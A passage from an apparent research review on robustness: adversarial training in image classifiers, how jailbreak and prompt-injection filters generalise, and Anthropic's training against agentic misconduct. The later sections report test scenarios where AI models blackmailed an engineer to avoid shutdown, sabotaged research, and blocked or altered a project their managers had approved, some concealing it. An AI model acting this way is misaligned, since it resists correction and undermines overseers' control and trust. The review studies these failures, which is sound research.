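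The main exception was training on more data. A network trained on 11,000 image classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. These gains were small for such a large increase in data, and they were inconsistent. One ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million Google images as the model above had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

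Adversarial training did help in one kind of test, which takes short runs of video frames that look nearly identical to people and scores a model on the frame it handles worst. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. Neighbouring frames differ by small changes, which is roughly what these models had been trained to ignore. Among ResNet-50 networks, however, adversarial training made the models more consistent but lowered their accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second.

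### What a comparison of finished models cannot show

The 204 models differ in architecture, data, training time and the care their developers took, so if a model with extra data does well, the data may not be the reason. For example, the two models trained on Google's 300 million images had different designs and training methods, and only one beat the baseline.

Training on the kind of images used in one test may not improve accuracy on another, even when accuracy on the two tests is correlated. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on brightened or blurred images predicted accuracy on new datasets better than most synthetic measures did, yet models trained with brightness changes or blur gained no substantial effective robustness on those datasets. Conversely, a near-zero correlation across dozens of methods does not prove that every one of them is useless, since a few good ones may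 barely change the average.

To study the role of data, Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second, and on subsets with fewer classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. A random fraction of a dataset has the same distribution as the whole, so this result is consistent with the view that extra data helps by adding new kinds of image. They mention another possibility, that the benefit appears only once a dataset is much larger than ImageNet.

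### Paintings, toys and French shopfronts

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) objected that augmentation can help on natural shifts, given the right kind of test. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys, sculptures and embroideries. The original ImageNet excluded drawings and paintings.

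They also introduced an augmentation called DeepAugment. It passes each training picture through a network designed to compress or sharpen images, and randomly damages that network, for instance by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign. The resulting picture has strange colours and textures but shows the same object. DeepAugment doesn't search for the classifier's errors, so it is augmentation but not adversarial training. AugMix, an older method, blends simple distortions of a picture. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50.

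| Training | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| Ten times more labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| Random speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 54.0 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |

Together, the two augmentations reduced error on the renditions by more than 10 points, with almost no increase in error on ordinary photographs. Adversarial training produced the smallest gap between the two error rates but the highest error on both kinds of image, so a small drop in accuracy from photographs to renditions is a poor measure of success.

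Taori and colleagues tested the same augmentations on ImageNet-R and agreed that they helped, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points. They had claimed only that current methods offer little or no benefit on natural shifts, so the new result narrows their conclusion more than it refutes it. The two teams got different results for adversarial training. The best adversarially trained model in Taori's collection gained 5.7 points of accuracy on the renditions, while the one in the table lost almost 5. "Adversarial training" covers procedures with very different effects, and the model that gained also had extra layers for removing noise from its internal features.

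In another of the new tests, Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise 20 kinds of business from Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. Error rates roughly doubled on shopfronts in France, and no augmentation helped much. Their explanation is that augmentation mainly stops a model from relying on texture. A painting of a lighthouse differs from a photograph in texture, whereas a French pharmacy differs from an American one in architecture and design, which none of the distortions imitated.

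The choice of test also affects the evidence that more training data helps. In Taori's collection, models trained on extra data reached an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R. But Instagram contains many drawings and toys, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, so the renditions in ImageNet-R are hardly a shift for a model trained on Instagram images. On ImageNetV2, accuracy is 11 to 14 points lower than on ImageNet, but other researchers estimated that only 3.6 points of that drop would remain after correcting for a statistical bias in how its makers selected the pictures. If that estimate is right, ImageNetV2 leaves little room for any method to show a gain in robustness.

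### Hard photographs that nobody altered

ImageNet-A tests models on real photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, describe how they built it:

1. They downloaded pictures that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had tagged with one of 200 ImageNet classes.
2. They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each picture. They discarded the picture if either classifier got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
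3. They limited how often any one confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, could appear.
4. They chose clear pictures by hand and checked the labels.

For dragonflies, selection reduced 81,413 pictures to 8,925, then to 1,452 and finally to 80. People recognise about 90% of the 7,500 images in the full set. Each picture is a natural input, but the collection does not represent what a deployed model would receive, because selection kept only the rare pictures that cause failures.

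A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A. With adversarial training it scored 1.68%, or about 37 fewer pictures classified correctly. Training on pictures repainted in the style of artworks, which greatly improves accuracy on synthetic corruptions, added 0.13 points to the original score. CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, was the best augmentation and reached 7.3%. Pre-training on ten times more labelled images gave 11.4%, and a redesigned network of about the same depth gave 14.6% with no extra data.

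These scores are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on less extreme photographs. The filter was a ResNet-50, so another ResNet-50 scores near zero by design, and a network with a different architecture has an advantage because it makes different mistakes. The effect appears as a sharp bend in Taori and colleagues' plot. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

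Training on the hard pictures themselves did not help either. A ResNet-50 trained further on 80% of ImageNet-A still had an accuracy below 2% on the remaining 20%. Most crafted examples are much easier to learn from because the method that makes them leaves a regular pattern, whereas the six thousand photographs used for this training have little in common except that a classifier failed on them.

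### AdvProp: two sets of normalisation statistics

Comparisons of finished models suggested that adversarial training does little for ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) found a way to make it useful, using a controlled experiment. They aimed to improve accuracy on unaltered images, not to defend against attacks, and attributed the usual loss of accuracy to mixing two distributions in one network.

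Their explanation concerns batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks. During training, the network processes images in small batches. For each internal feature, batch normalisation subtracts the batch average and divides by the standard deviation, so that later layers receive values on a consistent scale. This works well if all the images come from similar distributions. Suppose a feature averages 0 on clean images and 4 on adversarial ones. In an evenly mixed batch the average is 2, so later layers receive clean values that are too low on average and adversarial values that are too high.

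AdvProp, their method, keeps two sets of normalisation statistics and shares all the other weights. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of clean images and attack the current network, using the adversarial set of statistics, to make an altered copy of each image.
2. Run the clean images through the network with the clean statistics and calculate the loss.
3. Run the altered copies through the same network with the adversarial statistics and calculate the loss.
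4. Add the two losses and adjust the weights.

The share $w$ of crafted examples in the earlier mixture formula is one half. After training, the developer discards the adversarial statistics, so the finished network is no larger than an ordinary one.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on EfficientNets, a family of networks numbered by size:

| Network | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, AdvProp | ImageNet-A, ordinary | ImageNet-A, AdvProp |
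|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 81.7% | 81.9% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 29.4% | 34.4% |
| B7 | 84.5% | 85.2% | 37.7% | 44.7% |

Larger networks gained more from training on adversarial images. B7's average error score on synthetic corruptions fell from 59.4 to 52.9. Small networks did best with very weak attacks. The smallest, B0, scored 77.6% when no pixel changed by more than one brightness level and 77.1% when the limit was four, whereas B7 did slightly better with the higher limit. This would be expected if adversarial images compete for a small network's capacity.

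In the ablations, AdvProp's separate statistics for clean and adversarial images improved accuracy by amounts that varied with the model and test set. Training B3 only on adversarial images, as in the min-max formula, lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. Mixing clean and adversarial images with shared statistics lowered the accuracy of all four ResNets tested by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8. B7 with shared statistics did almost as well as with AdvProp on ImageNet (85.1%) but scored 4.3 points lower on ImageNet-A (40.4%). The other 2.7 points of AdvProp's 7-point gain on ImageNet-A came from adding adversarial images.

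Xie and colleagues also ran the trained networks on clean images using the statistics meant for adversarial ones. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points for B0 and 1.9 for B7, so larger networks seem to represent the two kinds of image more similarly. The drop in accuracy fits the finding that adversarial images lie off the surface that real images lie on.

AdvProp's gain on ImageNet-A is about what the ordinary EfficientNets would predict. Between B5 and B7, without AdvProp, accuracy rises by 0.8 points on ImageNet and 8.3 on ImageNet-A, a ratio of about one to ten. At that rate, AdvProp's 0.7-point gain on ImageNet would predict a gain of about 7 points on ImageNet-A, which matches the actual gain. Two networks are a crude baseline, but they suggest that AdvProp made B7 a better classifier in general rather than one especially resistant to hard photographs. The gain still counts as transfer. There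 is some sign of a benefit beyond general accuracy on ImageNet-R, where Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 7.5 points for an AdvProp model.

### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) gives a reason to expect adversarial training to harm performance under some natural shifts. The paper distinguishes core features, which determine the label, from spurious features, which only occur alongside it in the training data, such as water in pictures of ducks.

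They start with a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ as a weighted sum of features $X$ with weights $\theta$. An attacker may change the features by an amount of size at most $\varepsilon$, and can then move the prediction by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$. The type of norm, $q$, depends on how the attacker's limit is defined. The worst squared error on one example is therefore $(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q)^2$. If the ordinary error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$, its average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma_\theta$, and the average adversarial loss is

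$$\sigma_\theta^2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

Adversarial training thus penalises large weights, and a model can reduce them by spreading its prediction over more features. In an extreme case, the training data has one core feature and a background feature that is an exact copy of it. Weights of $(1, 0)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ then give identical predictions, so ordinary training does not favour either. If the attacker's limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change, $q$ is 2 and the penalty depends on $\|\theta\|_2$, which is 1 for the first model and 0.71 for the second, so adversarial training favours the second. If the background later varies independently of the core feature, with both at variance 1, this shift gives the second model a mean squared error of $\tfrac12$ and the first model none.

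The result changes if the limit applies to each feature separately, as in most image attacks. The penalty then depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both models. But if the background feature is three times as large as the core one, a model with a weight of $\tfrac13$ on the background alone makes the same predictions with a third of the penalty. Under this kind of attack, the model shifts weight to spurious features only when they are larger in scale than the core ones.

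To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones. One test used pictures of objects pasted onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or chosen at random. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by a relative 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 18.9% for one trained against strong Euclidean attacks. The absolute drop was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten models trained against Euclidean attacks, but in only five of the ten trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The pattern was similar for land birds pasted onto water and water birds pasted onto land. These tests change only the background, so they are good evidence about its effect, although the pictures are artificial.

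The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. On ObjectNet, adversarially trained models kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy than ordinary models did. But less accurate models can keep a smaller share even when they lie exactly on the kind of baseline Taori used. If a shift lowers every model's log-odds of a correct answer by 1.5, a model with 76% accuracy falls to 41% and keeps 54% of its score, while a model with 60% accuracy falls to 25% and keeps 42%. Adversarial training had lowered the models' ImageNet accuracy, so some of the loss on ObjectNet may have nothing to do with backgrounds. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation.

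The findings of AdvProp and this study are compatible. Moayeri and colleagues tested networks trained to resist attacks, including some very strong ones. Xie and colleagues gave clean images half the weight in training, used weak attacks, and obtained their gains using only the statistics computed from clean images.

### Does protection against attacks survive a shift?

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 adversarially trained models on standard images, on shifted images that were unlike the training set, and against attacks the models had not trained on. The leading model for CIFAR-10 withstood attacks on 70.7% of standard images, 44.4% of shifted images and 35.8% of images under unfamiliar attacks. Models that were more robust to begin with lost more robustness.

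Robust accuracy on standard images predicted robust accuracy on shifted images well under many shifts, as was also true of clean accuracy. Extrapolating this trend for ImageNet, the team estimated that existing methods could reach at most 43% robust accuracy on shifted images. Extra data, augmentation and larger models had little or no effect beyond what the trend predicted, though a few adversarial training methods looked promising.

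Robustness to small pixel changes was also a poor predictor of robustness to other attacks, such as recolouring or bending the image. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, report better transfer between attacks, but the attacks they compared were very similar. They worked mainly with a small network that recognises clothing, adding noise to one layer and shaping the noise to match the effect of a particular attack or distortion. Noise modelled on one gradient attack protected about equally well against the others, but noise modelled on one natural-looking distortion, such as motion blur, mostly did not help against a different one.

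### Vision-language models

Many current systems no longer rely on a classifier trained only on ImageNet. OpenAI trained CLIP on image–caption pairs from the web, and it can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". Some larger models use its image component to process pictures and answer questions about them. Several teams have trained CLIP further on adversarial images to protect it against attacks.

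Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 such vision-language models, including three versions of CLIP from OpenAI and six adversarially trained models. The adversarially trained models averaged 34.17% accuracy on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects that carry a misleading written label. Both scores were lower than plain CLIP's, although accuracy on ImageNet itself was comparable. The group averages may hide differences in network size, but all six began as CLIP models, so this is closer to a controlled comparison than most in Taori's collection. It extends the ResNet-50 result in *Natural Adversarial Examples* to models trained on far more data. The earlier difference was hard to interpret because accuracy was near zero, which is not the case here.

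SigLIP2, a newer model from another family, was the most robust overall. Jia and colleagues suspect the reason is more varied training data. That would agree with Taori's main exception, but SigLIP2 also has a different training objective, so the cause is again uncertain.

The timing of adversarial training may matter. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* covers models that were trained on adversarial images only after their main training. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes adversarial training that begins with CLIP's original pre-training and continues while a language model learns to answer questions about images. It reports that the resulting models are highly robust to attacks and still broadly useful. If they also do well on unaltered hard photographs, the losses that Jia and colleagues measured would come from late fine-tuning rather than from adversarial images themselves.

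AdvProp's result is harder to extend to these models. Most use transformers, which usually normalise each image separately and so have no batch statistics to split between clean and adversarial images. A developer would need another way to separate the two, and the gains on EfficientNets do not show whether one would work.

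## Experiments on language-model safety training and filters

Chatbot developers use crafted attacks to train both the language model and a filter. The model has to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. The filter is a separate classifier that blocks prompts it labels malicious. The training prompts often come from public collections or from other language models. Kaur's comparison suggests that two well-known collections cover a much narrower range than real queries do.

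A malicious prompt may ask openly for something harmful. A jailbreak disguises such a request so that the model no longer refuses it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else.

### Holding out whole datasets

Developers usually test filters by cross-validation. They pool prompts from several datasets, randomly split the pool into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. Each test prompt comes from a dataset that also supplied training prompts, so this is close to a same-kind test. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared cross-validation with a stricter procedure that holds out one whole dataset at a time for testing.

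Fomin trained a filter to detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The filter is a logistic regression that turns a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers into a probability that a prompt is malicious. The numbers come from the last layer of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, at the prompt's final position. Two of the datasets contain attempts to extract the same password, so Fomin merged them and trained the filter 17 times, each time leaving out one dataset and testing the filter on it.

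The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), as in the botnet experiments. Here it is the chance that the filter scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. The filter's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets, so the share of pairs of malicious and harmless prompts that it ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other language models, AUC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

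Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy:

| Dataset | Trained on other prompts from this dataset | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (attacks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (company emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
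| Deepset (attacks and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so the small differences in the last two rows may mean little. Results on held-out datasets were also hard to predict. The filter recognised 90.8% of the AdvBench prompts but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although both collections consist of harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of one set of injections with Llama-3.1-8B and none with a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B.

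The drop in AUC has more than one possible cause. Leaving out a dataset removes its style, but it can also remove the only examples of a kind of attack, as with password extraction. The held-out AUC also pools scores from 17 separately trained filters. If one filter gives higher scores overall than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each filter ranks its own prompts well. Pooling can't be the whole explanation, since AUC within single datasets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

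Fomin works at Zenity, a security company, and the paper compares the filter favourably with several released products. The fall from 0.996 to 0.912 is less open to suspicion than that comparison, because it counts against Fomin's own filter and other researchers can repeat the test with public datasets and published code. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) also cites a separate evaluation, Gate AI, which holds out whole datasets to test whether one alarm threshold works across them.

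### How a filter can learn the source of a prompt

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only harmless ones. All the Enron emails are harmless, for example, so a filter can label them correctly by learning what an office email looks like. It will then tend to label an email as harmless even when it contains an injected instruction.

Based on the dataset sizes, a filter that recognised only which dataset a prompt came from, and always gave that dataset's more common label, would be right on about 90% of all the prompts, including every prompt in the eleven datasets with a single label. A filter could therefore achieve high accuracy in cross-validation without learning what makes a prompt malicious. Fomin's actual filter classified 81.8% of prompts correctly when they came from datasets left out of its training.

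Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Its input was the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the language model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one prompt. With the internal state itself as input, accuracy was 89.1%.

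A recognisable source does not prove that the filter uses it. Fomin therefore examined a version of the filter built on the autoencoder's features and measured how much each feature's weight depended on individual datasets. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

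A feature with a retention near 1 is about as useful whichever dataset is left out. A low or negative value means the feature's weight depended on one dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and one kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out. The count depends heavily on the cutoff, with 7 features below 0.3 and 28 below 0.7.

However, deleting those 14 features changed AUC by only about 0.1 points on a scale of 100, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and a shortcut from source to label cannot explain all of it, because five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts had an average gap of 12.5 points. A mixed dataset may still have regularities of its own, for instance if its attacks and harmless prompts came from different authors.

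### Fixes that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies. They changed accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

The "adversarial training" listed in the abstract differs from the kind described by the min-max formula. A second network predicted which dataset a prompt came from, using the filter's internal representation, and training changed that representation to make the prediction harder. No attacks were added to the training data. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points overall, but the effect was unstable, with one dataset gaining 13 points and another losing 9. Fomin acknowledges that better settings might exist. The result is consistent with the earlier theoretical objection that matching the representations of two distributions does not supply the missing labels.

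As a second remedy, Fomin found the 16 directions in the model's internal state that best distinguished the datasets and removed them before training the filter. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. Some of what identifies a dataset therefore also helps to identify an attack. The effect on individual datasets was much larger than the average. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of injected emails and fell by 34.4 on a set of injections in the output of software tools.

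The other remedies gave more weight to small datasets or rare kinds of attack, balanced harmful and harmless prompts, or switched off the features with low retention. All seven use only the data already collected. Another experiment suggests that related sources can matter a great deal. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, average accuracy on the two was 71.1%. Holding out both at once lowered it to 44.6%. But accuracy on the injected emails rose by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were also held out, so adding a related source can lower accuracy too.

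*GuardNet* (2026) describes a filter whose early version scored well on data like its training data but had an F1 of only 0.46 on a held-out dataset. Later versions were also trained on prompts in other languages, subtler injections and attacks written by people, with each source limited to 50,000 examples so that none would dominate. The paper compares these versions on 50 prompts written by a language model. That test is too small and artificial to show whether the added variety solved the problem.

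### New attacks and real users' prompts

A filter can also be tested on an entire type of jailbreak left out of its training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) did this with a BERT-based classifier. Detection remained nearly perfect for three types that closely resembled others in the training data, and fell most for the type least similar in meaning to the rest. The number of remaining training examples also depended on which type was left out, which explains some of the variation in detection.

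Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten released filters on prompts from public collections and on 145 newly written ones. The filter with the highest overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that some filters had trained on the public prompts. But many of the new prompts present a harmful request as business or research, which may make them harder, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of novelty. Another filter's accuracy differed by only 6.5 percentage points between the two sets.

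A filter can also fail by blocking harmless prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used 200 prompts from a curated set of instructions to set the alarm thresholds of several detectors so that each would flag 5% of harmless prompts. When they applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts that real users had typed to a chatbot, one detector, which they tested with four language models, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them.

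Setting the threshold on real users' prompts controlled false alarms better but showed that the detectors missed many attacks of some kinds, even where AUC was high. AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no service could use. A detector can therefore score most attacks above most harmless prompts and still catch few attacks at a threshold that flags only a small share of harmless prompts.

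Tehabsim and colleagues also changed the attacks that a detector uses as reference examples. They replaced some of the examples with attacks of one kind, kept the total number the same, and reset the threshold each time. Detection of one kind of attack could improve while detection of others got worse. A developer who adds the latest attack to a filter's data and tests only on that attack would miss the worse detection of other attacks.

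### Training prompts built from user logs

If invented attacks are too narrow, a developer can take patterns from real ones. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) describes a way to do this to train the language model itself. The team started with two public logs of chatbot conversations, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Kaur later used. From conversations that a moderation program had flagged, they kept about 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly protected model. GPT-4 listed the ways each prompt tried to get past a model's safeguards, and the team merged duplicates to get about 5,700 patterns.

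To make a new training prompt, GPT-4 invented a plain harmful request, and a language model rewrote it using two to seven of these patterns, chosen at random. Two classifiers then discarded results that had drifted off topic or were no longer harmful. Only the patterns came from users. Their frequencies and combinations are artificial, like those of the real misspellings that Belinkov and Bisk placed at random.

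The WildJailbreak dataset has 262,000 prompts with responses, and nearly half of the prompts are harmless. Some of the harmless prompts are direct questions that contain alarming words or touch on sensitive subjects. Others use the same disguises as the attacks but ask for nothing harmful. The model should refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones.

The team trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, on 300,000 general examples and 200,000 from WildJailbreak, then left out parts of the safety data to find out what each contributed. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of harmless disguised prompts that the model refused.

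| Safety data | Direct harmful requests | New disguised attacks from WildJailbreak | Jailbreak templates written by people | Harmless disguised prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Direct prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
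| Disguised harmful prompts only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |

The second column of results shows that the full mixture removed 98% of the successful attacks when tested on attacks of the same kind as those used in training. It removed 79% on human-written templates, so most of the protection carried over to jailbreaks from another source. The two sources may overlap, since users of the logged chatbots may have pasted in similar templates. The model lost little general ability. Its score fell from 75.9% to 74.6% on one test of following instructions and rose from 5.84 to 6.29 on a test of longer conversations.

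Wrongful refusals depended on whether the training data contained harmless prompts in disguise. The two models that had seen disguised prompts only with refusals refused more than half of the harmless disguised prompts, while no other model in the table refused more than 2.8%. In those two models' training data, the disguise predicted the right response, much as an email format predicted "harmless" for Fomin's filter.

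A test written in a different style would not have revealed this fault. On XSTest, a set of direct questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, the model trained only on harmful prompts refused 10.0% of the questions, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on the full mixture and 8.4% for the model trained without safety data.

Adding the harmless disguised prompts also appears to have improved protection. Among models trained only on disguised prompts, the success rate of the human-written templates fell from 44.3% to 16.0% when the harmless prompts were added. A model that cannot rely on the disguise has to respond to the underlying request, which should help when the disguise is unfamiliar. This explanation is uncertain because the two models probably also differed in the amount of safety data.

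The ablations compare parts of WildJailbreak with one another. They do not include a model trained on the same number of prompts built from invented patterns, so they cannot show how much the user logs contributed. The 1.6% figure represents four wrongful refusals on 250 prompts made by the same method as the training data, so it does not estimate the refusal rate on live traffic.

### Advice conversations instead of test scenarios

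WildJailbreak's training prompts closely resemble the attacks they train models to resist. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, tried training data with little resemblance to the test scenarios. It had found that models working as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks, sometimes acted badly in fictional dilemmas. In up to 96% of runs of one scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

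Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes several attempts to prevent this in a related model, Claude Sonnet 4. Success meant lowering the model's average rate of misconduct, which started at 22%, across three scenarios where it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first had the model respond to scenarios that closely resembled the test, then trained it on only the transcripts in which it behaved well. This reduced misconduct only to 15%. When the responses also discussed the model's values and the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to 3%. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, explains that the researchers obtained these responses by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote them and deleting the instructions before training. They also enlarged the training set from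 about 30 million tokens (words or parts of words) to about 85 million, which lowered the rate to about 1%.

The alternative was a set of conversations called "difficult advice", in which a user describes a dilemma where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. In one example, a security engineer at an electricity company asks how much of the network an automatic system should be able to cut off without human approval. In the test, by contrast, the model faces the dilemma itself and has tools to act with. According to Anthropic, 3 million tokens of these conversations gave the same improvement as 28 times as much data from scenarios close to the test.

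The factor of 28 may reflect how the responses were written as well as distance from the test, because the two sets differed in both. For the advice conversations, Claude rewrote every response after comparing it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on the same kind of data without this step left misconduct at 19%, barely below where it started. They describe no such rewriting for the scenarios close to the test. To isolate the effect of distance, they would have to rewrite the responses in both sets in the same way and compare equal amounts of data.

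Other training data that differed greatly from the test also helped. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, the researchers added descriptions of software tools to ordinary chat exercises. The exercises never required the tools, but the model's behaviour in the test scenarios improved slightly faster.

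### Why distant training data is stronger evidence

When a model is trained on scenarios like those in the test, an improvement is ambiguous, as it is on any test that resembles the training data. The model may have become less willing to harm people to achieve a goal, or it may have learned to recognise this type of scenario and give the expected response.

Let $G$ be the general explanation and $R$ the explanation by recognition. An improvement changes the odds between them by the ratio of how strongly each predicts it:

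$$\frac{\Pr(G \mid \text{gain})}{\Pr(R \mid \text{gain})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{gain} \mid G)}{\Pr(\text{gain} \mid R)} \times \frac{\Pr(G)}{\Pr(R)}$$

If the training scenarios are close to the test, a gain might have probability 0.9 whether the model changed in a general way ($G$) or only learned to recognise the training scenarios, so seeing a gain leaves the odds unchanged. If the training data are advice conversations, which are unlike anything in the test, a gain might have probability 0.6 under a general change but only 0.05 if the model just learned to recognise those conversations. A gain then multiplies the odds in favour of $G$ by 12. These numbers are invented, but the ratio of the two probabilities will be well above 1 whenever the training data share few surface features with the test.

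Anthropic also ran a broader automated assessment that covers many kinds of misconduct. Training on the scenarios close to the test did not improve the results of this assessment, while the model trained on advice did best on its overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on scenarios close to the test, showed a similar pattern. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. The released models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

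The advice data were not wholly independent of the test, because the process that generated them began with a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers. The researchers also tried many datasets and judged them on the same three scenarios, so the best dataset's result may be partly due to selection. The argument also does not rule out an explanation between $G$ and $R$. Both the advice conversations and the test scenarios present a conspicuous ethical choice, and a model may have learned to think carefully whenever it notices one. It might not notice the choice in ordinary work, where it may be a single line in a long spreadsheet.

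All these scores, including those from the broader assessment, come from constructed situations. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original blackmail test, but Anthropic acknowledges that its methods cannot rule out other situations in which a model would do serious harm.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for such situations with newer models. In one simulation, an agent works on an AI research project that its managers have decided to go ahead with despite its objections. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, Opus 4.8 in 5 and Opus 4.7 in 2. The Claude models told the team what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and concealed it in 11. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has applied its new training methods to every released model from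 Opus 4.5 onwards, so these three Claude models had received them. A perfect score on the blackmail test therefore did not guarantee that a model would follow instructions in this simulation.

These rates do not estimate how often the models misbehave in use. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on some of the models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model may also act differently if it identifies the scenario as a possible test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that possibility in 12 of its 20 runs, and a model can identify a possible test without its output mentioning it.

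## Evidence from deployed systems

OpenAI and Anthropic have published measurements on live traffic from their own language-model services. These measurements cover filters trained partly or mainly on synthetic text, and a method for forecasting how a new model will behave in use.

### A moderation filter and its training data

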